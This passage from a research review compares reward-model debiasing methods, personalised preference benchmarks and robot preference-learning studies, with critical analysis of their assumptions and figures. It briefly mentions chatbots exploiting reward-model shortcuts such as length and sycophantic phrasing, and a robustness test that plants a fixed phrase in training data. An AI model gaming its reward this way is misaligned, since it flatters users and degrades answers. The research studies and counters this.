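5. The final reward model learns from the original comparisons and the new pairs together.

If Δ is the first answer's score minus the second's, and σ(Δ) is the Bradley–Terry probability that the first wins, the loss for a tie is

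−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are two points apart. The printed formula has an extra minus sign, presumably by mistake, which would favour large differences. The tied pairs train the model to give no credit for whatever distinguishes two useless answers, including differences that no designer thought of.

Srivastava and colleagues assume that the relationship between the causal attributes and the reward would stay the same if a different person labeled the data. But if B replaces A as the labeler, length starts to matter, and if C replaces B, its effect reverses. Length therefore can't be a causal attribute under this assumption, even if it decides many of B's and C's choices. The assumption is reasonable for factual accuracy, which all three users want, but for matters of taste it puts whatever people disagree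 about in the same category as accidental patterns in the data.

Srivastava and colleagues also assume in their mathematical analysis that causal attributes don't influence spurious ones. Length fits this assumption poorly, because adding a missing fact usually makes an answer longer. They themselves mention that length can change with clarity.

Crome improves accuracy on pooled benchmarks. Its best version, built on the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT, scored 87.8 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 81.2 for an ordinary reward model and 82.5 for RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. The largest gains over RRM were in safety (87.1 against 74.7) and reasoning (94.4 against 87.3). However, across six combinations of language model and reward-model type, Crome did worse than RRM on ordinary chat in five and on difficult chat in three. Preferences about style presumably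 matter most in conversation, although these results don't show that style caused the losses.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested 23 alterations meant to preserve an answer's meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Crome outperformed RRM on 21 of them. Versions with tied pairs were more robust than a version with only the rewritten answers from step 2, so the ties seem to affect how the model scores relevant answers. In principle, a model could give both answers in every tied pair the same score and still prefer short answers whenever they fit the question.

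### Two other ways of deciding what is spurious

CausalRM, Yang and colleagues' method, splits the representation of a prompt and answer into two parts and computes the score from the first part only. A second predictor is trained to predict people's choices from the other part, while the encoder is trained to make that as hard as possible. A decoder also has to reconstruct the original representation from both parts, which encourages the second part to keep information that the score doesn't need.

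Yang and colleagues give length, stylistic bias and sycophantic (overly agreeable) phrasing as examples of what belongs in the second part. But no term in their loss refers specifically to these features. The loss separates information by whether it predicts people's choices, and length does predict them in a dataset where longer answers tend to win. A further term limits how much information the first part holds. This limit may remove weak shortcuts, but it could also remove a weak preference.

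CausalRM nevertheless largely resisted a shortcut that the researchers planted. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 per cent of the chosen answers and 20 per cent of the rejected ones in the training data, and to 30 per cent of both in the test data. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy on test data from the same source fell by 11.4 percentage points for an ordinary reward model and 1.7 for CausalRM. The phrase did predict choices during training, so the training loss alone doesn't obviously explain CausalRM's smaller drop.

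CausalRM's scores also varied little with the length of maths solutions. That comparison is less conclusive because it used solutions to different problems, and longer solutions may go with harder problems.

CIRM, a method from Shinoda and colleagues, treats a fixed list of five features as biases: an answer's length in characters, its number of paragraph breaks, the share of its words that also appear in the question, its exclamation marks, and its bold text. It uses 500 examples to find the neurons (individual units of the network) whose activity rises or falls most consistently with each feature. When the model scores a new answer, CIRM replaces those neurons' activity with its median over the 500 examples. This changes less than 2 per cent of the neurons and requires no retraining.

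In CIRM, the researchers name the biases to suppress, whereas in CausalRM, what counts as irrelevant depends on whose choices are in the training data. If CausalRM learned only from B's choices, a preference for short answers would help predict those choices and could remain in the part that determines the score. CIRM would still be trained to suppress that preference, even in a reward model for B alone.

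The next table shows the percentage of correct choices for FsfairX on RM-Bench. The benchmark has one set of pairs in which the more stylish answer is right and another in which it is wrong, and the overall score also includes a third set. The length penalty subtracts 0.001 points per character, and the regression method estimates the effect of length and subtracts it.

| Version of FsfairX | Stylish answer is right | Stylish answer is wrong | Overall |
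|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| Length penalty | 82.4 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| Regression on length | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| CIRM | 89.0 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

A length penalty adds a preference for short answers, meant to cancel an existing preference for long ones. It doesn't make the reward invariant to length. If two answers would otherwise tie and one is 1,000 characters longer, the penalty gives the shorter one a 73 per cent chance of winning. This may suit B, but it is wrong for C and unnecessary for A.

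CIRM avoids the trade-off for FsfairX largely by changing very little. It altered about 1,900 of the model's 2.2 million neurons. On RewardBench pairs where the shorter answer was right, it raised accuracy from 77.9 to 78.0 per cent, whereas the length penalty raised it to 85.1 per cent. When a chatbot was trained on FsfairX's choices, CIRM raised the chatbot's length-adjusted win rate against a reference model from 37.8 to 39.5 per cent, but made its answers only about 1 per cent shorter.

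### Style as a preference

Work on personalization treats many of the same features as things a user may want. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) describes a chatbot's users with 42 attributes taken from an earlier method, Drift. They include "Concise", "Formal", "Vivid", "Exclamatory" and "Sycophant". CIRM counts exclamation marks as a bias, and CausalRM's designers count sycophantic phrasing as one, but in EXACT either can be part of a user's profile.

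EXACT never retrains the chatbot. For each pair of answers that a user has compared, it looks for a set of attributes S that maximizes

log π(chosen | prompt, S) − log π(rejected | prompt, S)

where π is the probability that the language model gives to an answer when the attributes follow the prompt. It adds one attribute at a time, always taking the one that helps most, and normally stops at three. This means checking 123 options rather than all 11,480 possible sets of three. When the user writes a new prompt, EXACT finds their most similar earlier prompt and adds its attributes to the new one, as in "Attributes: Direct, Concise, Analytic".

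The method searches for a similar prompt because one person can want different styles for different topics. In a public dataset of human preferences, one user preferred numbered steps for cooking lasagne but flowing prose for advice on last-minute studying. A single formatting setting would be wrong for one of those requests, even if it applied only to that user.

On PRISM, a dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers, EXACT predicted 65.9 to 66.6 per cent of choices correctly, depending on the language model. Putting the user's history in the prompt was right for 54.8 to 59.3 per cent, and training a reward model for each user was right for 49.6 to 58.9 per cent. On a second dataset, of choices between summaries, EXACT did best with two of the three language models, but the per-user reward model narrowly beat it with the third (60.8 against 60.3 per cent).

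Each PRISM run used ten users with about 20 comparisons each and held out a fifth of the comparisons, about 40, for testing. Chance alone should make accuracy vary by about seven points between samples of this size, yet the reported standard deviations across three samples are all about one point or less. That is hard to explain unless the test sets were larger than the description implies.

EXACT's attributes also don't reliably describe what a user wants. One choice between two answers gives far too little information to identify three attributes out of 42, so the result depends heavily on the language model's associations with each word. EXACT always selects three attributes per comparison, even for user A, who doesn't care about style. One attribute is called "Base" and may be neutral, but the method has no explicit way to record indifference.

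### A benchmark for personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognize what a particular person wants. The benchmark has 2,830 pairs of answers, each for a different user's question about the arts, lifestyle or society. Each question has a personal rubric, taken from an existing dataset, that lists points the user wanted the answer to address, such as communication with a supervisor. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer to satisfy the rubric and another to avoid it.

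Human raters scored how well the answers met the rubric on a scale with a maximum of 5. Depending on the subject, the chosen answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 and the rejected ones 1.4 to 1.5. The raters also found the rejected answers somewhat worse in general, although Ma and colleagues say that the answers differ only in how well they meet personal needs. For questions about society, for example, average helpfulness was 4.97 for the chosen answers and 4.30 for the rejected ones.

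The best reward model was Gemini-3-Flash, which chose correctly 72.4 per cent of the time for the arts, 75.9 for lifestyle and 75.5 for society. Having written the answers may have helped it. When given the user's rubric and history, it scored between 97.8 and 99.1 per cent. The main test withheld the user's history, so the lower scores don't measure how well a model uses information about a person. A general reward model can still beat chance without that information, since some personal preferences are common.

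Adding the raw history to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. They were more accurate when a second model first used the history to predict the rubric, often more so than with no personal information. VPL, the method that infers a code for each user, scored 58 to 67 per cent without the history and 63 to 71 per cent with it. Ma and colleagues had to adapt VPL to a benchmark with only one question per user.

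Ma and colleagues also checked that a reward model couldn't do well by recognizing the style of the preferred answers. Simple classifiers given only features such as answer length, sentence length and punctuation, or only the frequencies of common function words, were right at most 65 per cent of the time. When another language model paraphrased all the answers, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points.

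These checks support the benchmark's purpose of testing whether an answer covers what the user asked for. But they also mean that the preferred answer depends on style in few of the pairs. A reward model that ignored length could score very well, so a high score would be no evidence that it could serve B or C.

### Can a debiased reward honour a request for a short answer?

Researchers who debias reward models can fairly reply that they are dealing with shortcuts in pooled data and chatbots that exploit those shortcuts, not trying to overrule B. The false answer about leaves helps nobody, not even C, and a chatbot whose answers have grown by a fifth serves B worse than before. B can still ask for a short answer if the reward is neutral about length.

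Whether this works depends on the invariance that the model has learned. Let q be the prompt, a an answer, and g·a an equally correct answer of a different length. A strict invariance requires

R(q, g·a) = R(q, a) for every prompt q

including "Answer in two sentences." The earlier proof about colour then applies to length, and a chatbot trained on this reward gains nothing by keeping its answer short. A conditional invariance requires the equality only for prompts that leave the length open, so the reward can still favour a short answer when B asks for one.

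Crome's definition allows length to matter when the question specifies it, because the true reward depends on the question, and following a request about length could count as relevance. Its tied pairs might still weaken the link between the requested length and the reward. If the unrelated question in step 3 called for two sentences, a two-sentence answer and a two-page one would be labelled equally bad.

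Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, define an artifact as a feature of an answer that is independent of both the prompt and the intention behind it. By that definition, a length that B requests is part of the intention. They train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from an answer, and treat a large error as a sign that the answer doesn't reflect what the prompt asked for. In tests, the decoder favoured the original answer over a restyled version 87.7 per cent of the time. Each training prompt had four answers, so if all four were short because the prompt requested brevity, the decoder might learn to associate short answers with that request.

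The same definition doesn't protect a preference that B never mentions. If B has always liked short answers but asks only why leaves change colour, the preference is independent of the prompt and counts as an artifact. EXACT may offer a way round this. It infers a lasting preference and writes it into each prompt, where a debiased reward model could treat it as part of the request. But Yu and colleagues did not use a debiased reward model, so their results don't show whether EXACT would work with one.

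CIRM poses a different risk because it sets the selected neurons to the same values whatever the prompt asks for. In FsfairX, enough information about length evidently remains to preserve the original bias, so the model might also still respond to B's request. A more thorough version of CIRM would be more likely to remove both the bias and that response.

A direct test would keep two correct answers fixed, one short and one long, and change only the prompt. The table shows which answer should score higher under each kind of invariance.

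| What the prompt asks for | Strict invariance | Conditional invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about length | Tie | Tie |
| Two sentences | Tie | Short answer |
| A detailed explanation | Tie | Long answer |

None of the results above comes from such a test. Accuracy on RewardBench or RM-Bench doesn't distinguish between the two columns, because both kinds of invariance would remove an unrequested preference for length. The closest evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who found that Gemini-3-Flash scored near-perfectly when given the user's rubric. This shows that a capable model can apply a stated preference when judging answers, but the rubrics were mainly about content and the experiment involved no debiasing.

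## Telling indifference from inattention, context and wrong guesses

A user can seem indifferent to a factor they care about. They may have been too busy with something else to teach the robot well, or the factor may matter only in some situations. A language model may also have ruled the factor out before the robot had any evidence about that user. In each case, the robot could adopt an invariance that the user doesn't want.

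### Two explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose someone guides a robot arm across a table with a cup of coffee. They keep the cup upright but pass a laptop at a different distance each time. To model this, Merker and colleagues give each feature two numbers: θᵢ, its weight in the user's reward, and βᵢ, how closely the user attended to it while teaching. The probability that the user demonstrates trajectory τ is then

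P(τ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

where φᵢ(τ) is the value of feature i for the whole trajectory. Only the product βᵢθᵢ appears, so indifference (θᵢ = 0) and inattention (βᵢ = 0) predict exactly the same behaviour. More demonstrations of the same kind can't separate them.

Comparisons have the same problem. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of choosing one option over another as η + βΔ. Δ is the difference in reward the person would see after careful thought, β is their attention to that difference, and η is a default leaning, such as a habit of picking the first option. When η is zero, an even split between the options can mean that either Δ or β is near zero.

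Xing suggests that response times could help. In a dataset of 25 people judging the angles of bars, a single choice carried almost no information about how large the difference was (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the options tied and 1.4 seconds when they differed most. But these people knew which property to look at. Someone who never notices the laptop might take just as long to answer as someone who doesn't care about it.

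Economists call the problem attribute non-attendance. *Attribute nonattendance in COVID‐19 vaccine choice* reports a survey experiment in China in which only about 9 per cent of people considered all four of a vaccine's attributes, and 73 per cent ignored its price. Researchers making such estimates can mistake a weak preference for none. In *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia*, Arora, Quaife and colleagues (2022) studied 404 health workers choosing between jobs with six attributes. Estimated non-attendance fell when the statistical model allowed the strength of preferences to vary between people.

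Some apparent indifference may also disappear when somebody points out the factor. *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics* compared people's choices about livestock markets before and after a reminder to pay attention. In one model, the estimated share of people who considered every attribute rose from 6 to 18 per cent, but in another it stayed below 1 per cent, so the evidence is weak.

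### Finding what the user taught badly

Merker and colleagues look for poorly taught features by measuring how much each one varies across a user's demonstrations. Someone watching the distance to the laptop should keep it fairly constant. Since some features naturally vary more than others, the researchers simulate demonstrators who do and don't attend to each feature, and record the variance in both cases. They then calculate which set of poorly taught features best explains the variances in the user's demonstrations. With k features there are 2ᵏ possible sets, or 16 for four features and about a million for 20.

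High variance in a user's demonstrations still doesn't distinguish inattention from indifference, so the method uses a language model, GPT-5.2, to label which features matter based on a description of the task. A feature counts as underspecified if GPT-5.2 labels it relevant and the user's demonstrations vary widely in it. Any feature GPT-5.2 labels irrelevant counts as irrelevant, whatever the user did.

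Low variance can also mislead. If every mug user B handles while teaching happens to be blue, colour never varies, and the test would presumably classify colour as something B had taught well.

The robot then names the underspecified feature and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people gave demonstrations after hearing such an explanation, after watching the robot's own attempt, and with no guidance. The learned reward improved by 0.021 on average after an explanation, on a scale from about 0 to 1, and got slightly worse in the other two conditions. However, the learning algorithm gave the named feature extra weight only after an explanation. When the researchers used the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

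The explanation was also ambiguous. When participants were told that the robot was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some moved the arm further away, while others brought it closer to show a safe working distance.

### Asking about the gaps

Merker, Walker and Bobu's next paper, *Asking Smarter Questions*, replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons, since someone who has already struggled to demonstrate a feature may struggle again. The robot sorts the features into three groups and uses them to build an informed prior, its belief about the user's weights before it asks anything. The belief is a bell curve with a separate block for each group:

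| Group | Centre of the belief | Precision of the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Estimate from the teaching | Precision from the teaching |
| Underspecified | 0 | 0, so no value is favoured |
| Irrelevant | 0 | λ = c × τ |

Precision is one divided by the variance, so a high precision holds a weight close to the centre. The number c is the share of ten language-model votes that the feature was irrelevant, and τ is the median precision of the well-taught weights. The robot discards what the teaching seemed to show about the last two groups, because any pattern there is probably accidental.

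The robot then asks the person to compare two trajectories, chosen so that the answer should reduce its uncertainty about the weights the most. The two usually differ in an underspecified feature, because most of the uncertainty is about the weights of such features. The robot can also name the feature and ask the person to focus on it. If it does, it assumes that the person ignored all other features and sets β to zero for them when it learns from the answer.

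The researchers simulated an arm carrying a utensil near a stove or a coffee cup near a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractors, and the simulated user had taught one or two of the relevant features badly. Across all 20 combinations, the informed prior scored 13.0 per cent higher than standard active preference learning after five questions and 11.3 per cent higher after ten. The headline figure of 30.8 per cent comes from one combination after four questions.

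A prior that corrected only the irrelevant features did better than the standard method but worse than the full informed prior. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from discarding misleading evidence about the underspecified features.

Explanations were less helpful in simulation. When one feature was underspecified, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. The weights have a limited total size, so as answers about one feature increased its weight, the others had to shrink. The robot learned that the laptop mattered, but not how much it mattered compared with keeping the cup upright.

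In the user study, by contrast, explanations helped. Twelve people answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions, with and without the informed prior and with and without explanations. Both the prior and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and the two together helped more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). The simulation and the user study may differ because the simulated person attended perfectly to every feature without help, which real people may not do.

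Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. They didn't significantly change whether people felt the questions covered what mattered, and people showed no significant preference for having explanations. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without guidance.

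These results don't show that the method can recognize indifference. The researchers told participants to care about all four features and gave the robot the correct grouping. A simulated demonstrator, rather than the participants, did the initial teaching. The study therefore measures how well the questions work when the diagnosis is right and nobody is indifferent.

### When a factor matters only sometimes

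Even a well-taught feature can look irrelevant if the person taught it in the wrong situation. Someone who lets a robot arm pass over a cold stove may still want it to avoid a hot one. Under the strict definition, distance from the stove is a signal factor for this person, but demonstrations with a cold stove make it look like a nuisance factor.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, deal with this by separating a feature's salience, or how much it matters in a given context, from the user's preference about it. Their reward is

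R(s) = Σᵢ θᵢ φ′ᵢ(s)

where φ′ᵢ is a calibrated feature, a small network that takes the ordinary feature and the whole state s and returns a number from 0 to 1. When the stove is cold, φ′ might be 1 at any distance. When it is hot, φ′ might be 0.1 close to the stove and 1 far away.

With θ = 1, moving away from the hot stove adds 0.9 to the reward, while moving away from the cold one adds nothing. A user who wants the arm near the heat, perhaps to keep a plate warm, could have the same calibrated feature with θ = −1. A user who doesn't care either way would have θ = 0.

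To train a calibrated feature, such as distance from the stove, the robot shows the user two states and asks in which one the robot better respects that feature. The user can answer that the two are equal, and so report directly that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off. The robot then learns the weights θ from ordinary preference comparisons.

The researchers tested the method on three simulated tasks and report that it needed a tenth as many preference comparisons as methods that learn one representation from many preferences. With five or ten comparisons, its accuracy was 3.9 to 14.9 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method.

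The tenfold saving doesn't include the questions used to train the representations. Every method first received 100 training questions if context affected one feature, or 300 if it affected three. Suppose a competing method then needs 100 comparisons to learn a preference and calibrated features need ten. With 100 training questions each, the totals are 200 and 110 for the first preference, a saving of less than half. For ten preferences, the totals are 1,100 and 200. Calibrating features is therefore useful mainly when many preferences share them.

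It is less clear how many people could share them. In an in-person study, 12 people taught a simulated robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how a stove's heat should affect its distance from the stove. They answered 100 questions about each, which the researchers expected to take eight to ten minutes. They then rated how well the results captured their preferences, on a scale from 4 to 28. The average rating was 12.3 for the original features, 19.4 after 25 questions, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100.

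Unlike in most of the studies so far, these participants described their own preferences. Six of the 12 gave the same general rule about sharp utensils, and seven gave the same rule about the stove. The others gave more specific rules. One reviewer grouped the answers, and a short answer such as "the sharper the utensil the further away" may leave out details that the person would have added if asked. But some differences were real. With the stove off, one user accepted the robot anywhere, while another still didn't want it directly above the stove. Distance from the stove when it's off matters only to the second user, so a calibrated feature trained on one user would be wrong for the other.

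Forsey-Smerek and colleagues acknowledge that in the simulations, the method sometimes failed to learn that a feature was irrelevant in a particular context, such as when the stove was off. They attribute this to gaps in the randomly chosen training questions. Such gaps were hard to avoid, because the stove's heat was a random number between 0 and 1 and would almost never have been exactly 0. The failure did not appear in the user study, which used a few fixed heat settings, including "off".

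### A user who cares about a distractor

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the language model is given the task but no information about the user. The prompt instructs it to judge whether "a typical human" would consider a feature necessary, and to answer no if this is unclear. Every simulated user gave the distractors zero weight, so the simulations did not test what happens when a user cares about one.

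One of the distractors in the coffee scene is a bowl. Suppose user B wants the coffee kept away from it, because an earlier spill ruined some fruit, but all ten votes call the bowl irrelevant. Let w be the true weight B gives to distance from the bowl, and suppose the robot shows B pairs of trajectories that differ only in this distance, by an amount d. If the preference is fairly weak, n answers move the robot's estimate of the weight to roughly

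w × (n d²/4) / (λ + n d²/4)

The paper doesn't report typical values of λ. If the well-taught weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, their precision is 100, and a unanimous vote gives λ = 100. With d = 1, ten answers then bring the estimate to 2.4 per cent of the true weight, and it takes 400 to get halfway. Even a six-to-four vote that the bowl is irrelevant gives λ = 60, and B still needs 240 answers to get halfway.

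B is also unlikely to see 400 such pairs, because the robot chooses questions it expects to be informative. In Xing's approximation, the expected information from a comparison is proportional to the variance of the robot's belief about the weight. If an underspecified weight has a standard deviation of 0.5, a question about it should yield 25 times as much information as one about the bowl.

In principle, B's answers can eventually overcome this prior, just as a user's demonstrations can overcome some mask errors in Masked IRL. An explanation removes that possibility. Suppose the robot tells B that it is uncertain about the laptop and shows two paths, one of which stays further from the laptop but passes over the bowl.

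- If B follows the instruction, B chooses the path over the bowl. The answer fits the robot's model and contains no information about the bowl.
- If B can't help thinking about the fruit, B chooses the other path. The robot has set β to zero for the bowl, so it concludes that B wants the coffee closer to the laptop.

Without an explanation, B's answers about the laptop might look inconsistent, which could warn the robot that something was missing. But if B cooperates and follows the instruction, the answers are consistent and give the robot no sign of a mistake.

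The number of answers needed to learn a person's preference rises quickly as their attention falls. By Xing's lower bound, it takes at least 3.24/(βδ)² answers to identify which of two options a person prefers with at most a 5 per cent chance of error, where β is their level of attention and δ is the size of the difference in reward. If βδ is 0.5, the minimum is about 13 answers. If attention then falls to a tenth, the minimum rises to about 1,300, and with no attention, no number of answers is enough.

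*Asking Smarter Questions* acknowledges that errors in the grouping carry over into the prior and suggests updating the groups as answers arrive. That could help B if the questions came without explanations, but answers to questions with explanations contain no information about the bowl. In their earlier paper, Merker and colleagues propose naming the uncertain features and asking whether they matter before collecting more demonstrations. PLGA already asks a user to describe a preference when its language model is unsure. To help B, however, the question would have to include features that the language model had confidently rejected.

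### The costs of the two errors

If the robot wrongly keeps a factor, it asks more questions and may learn a spurious correlation, but further answers can correct both problems. In the simulations, when the robot mistook a well-taught feature for an underspecified one, it performed worse at first but caught up as it received answers. If the robot wrongly ignores a factor, the error can last for as long as the person uses the robot.

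In a rough example, the two mistakes can waste very different amounts of time. Suppose that keeping colour means user A gives 20 unnecessary answers. At the pace expected in Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' study, that takes about two minutes, once. Now suppose that a robot that ignores colour puts away six mugs a day for user B, and puts the three red ones on the wrong shelf. If B takes ten seconds to move each one, B loses 30 seconds a day, or about three hours over a year.

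If p is the probability that a user cares about colour, ignoring it wastes 182p minutes on average and keeping it wastes 2(1 − p), so ignoring colour wastes less time only if p is below about 1 per cent. This threshold depends on the invented numbers. It would be higher if each unnecessary factor made the others harder to learn, and lower if wrongly ignoring colour could injure someone.

The language model is instructed to call a feature irrelevant whenever its importance is unclear. Merker and colleagues have good reason to limit the number of features, because long lists of questions tire people and the number of possible feature sets grows exponentially. But a robot can skip asking about the bowl without assuming that the bowl's weight in the reward is close to zero. It could give doubtful features a much weaker prior and still learn from any relevant answers.

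### Counting the questions

The simplest way to check k factors for n users is to ask every user about every factor, which takes kn questions. The table compares this with three alternatives for 20 factors and 1,000 users.

| Method | Questions per user | For 20 factors | For 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct question per factor | k | 20 | 20,000 |
| Ask about groups of four, then singly if the answer is yes | about 0.6k | 12 | 12,000 |
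| Ask whether each factor matters in light of each other factor | k(k − 1) | 380 | 380,000 |
| 50 comparisons per factor | 50k | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The second row assumes that each factor matters to a user with probability 0.1, independently of the others. About a third of the groups then contain a factor that matters. Grouping saves less if people care about more factors, and a person might overlook one item in a group. The third row covers cases like the stove, where one factor determines whether another matters, but not cases that depend on three or more factors together. The last row uses the number of comparisons after which ratings levelled off in the calibrated-features study. Those comparisons would take each user 80 to 100 minutes at the expected pace.

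Direct questions are easy to ask but unreliable. Participants in the DFA study failed to reject a false invariance 21 per cent of the time. If a user cares about three of the 20 factors and makes independent errors at that rate, the robot has only a 49 per cent chance of finding all three. Asking again would help if the errors were random, but not if the user consistently misunderstood the question.

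A designer could ask fewer questions by starting with a sample of users. If 300 people all say truthfully that a factor doesn't matter to them, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that it matters to fewer than about 1 per cent of the population they represent, which is roughly the threshold calculated above. Checking 20 factors this way takes 6,000 questions. If ten of the factors matter to nobody in the sample, the other 700 users need to answer only ten questions each, for a total of 13,000 instead of 20,000.

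This works only if the first 300 people resemble the later users, and it misses any factors that nobody thought to list. A language model could suggest more factors and an order for asking about them, which is a safer use of its guesses than ruling factors out.
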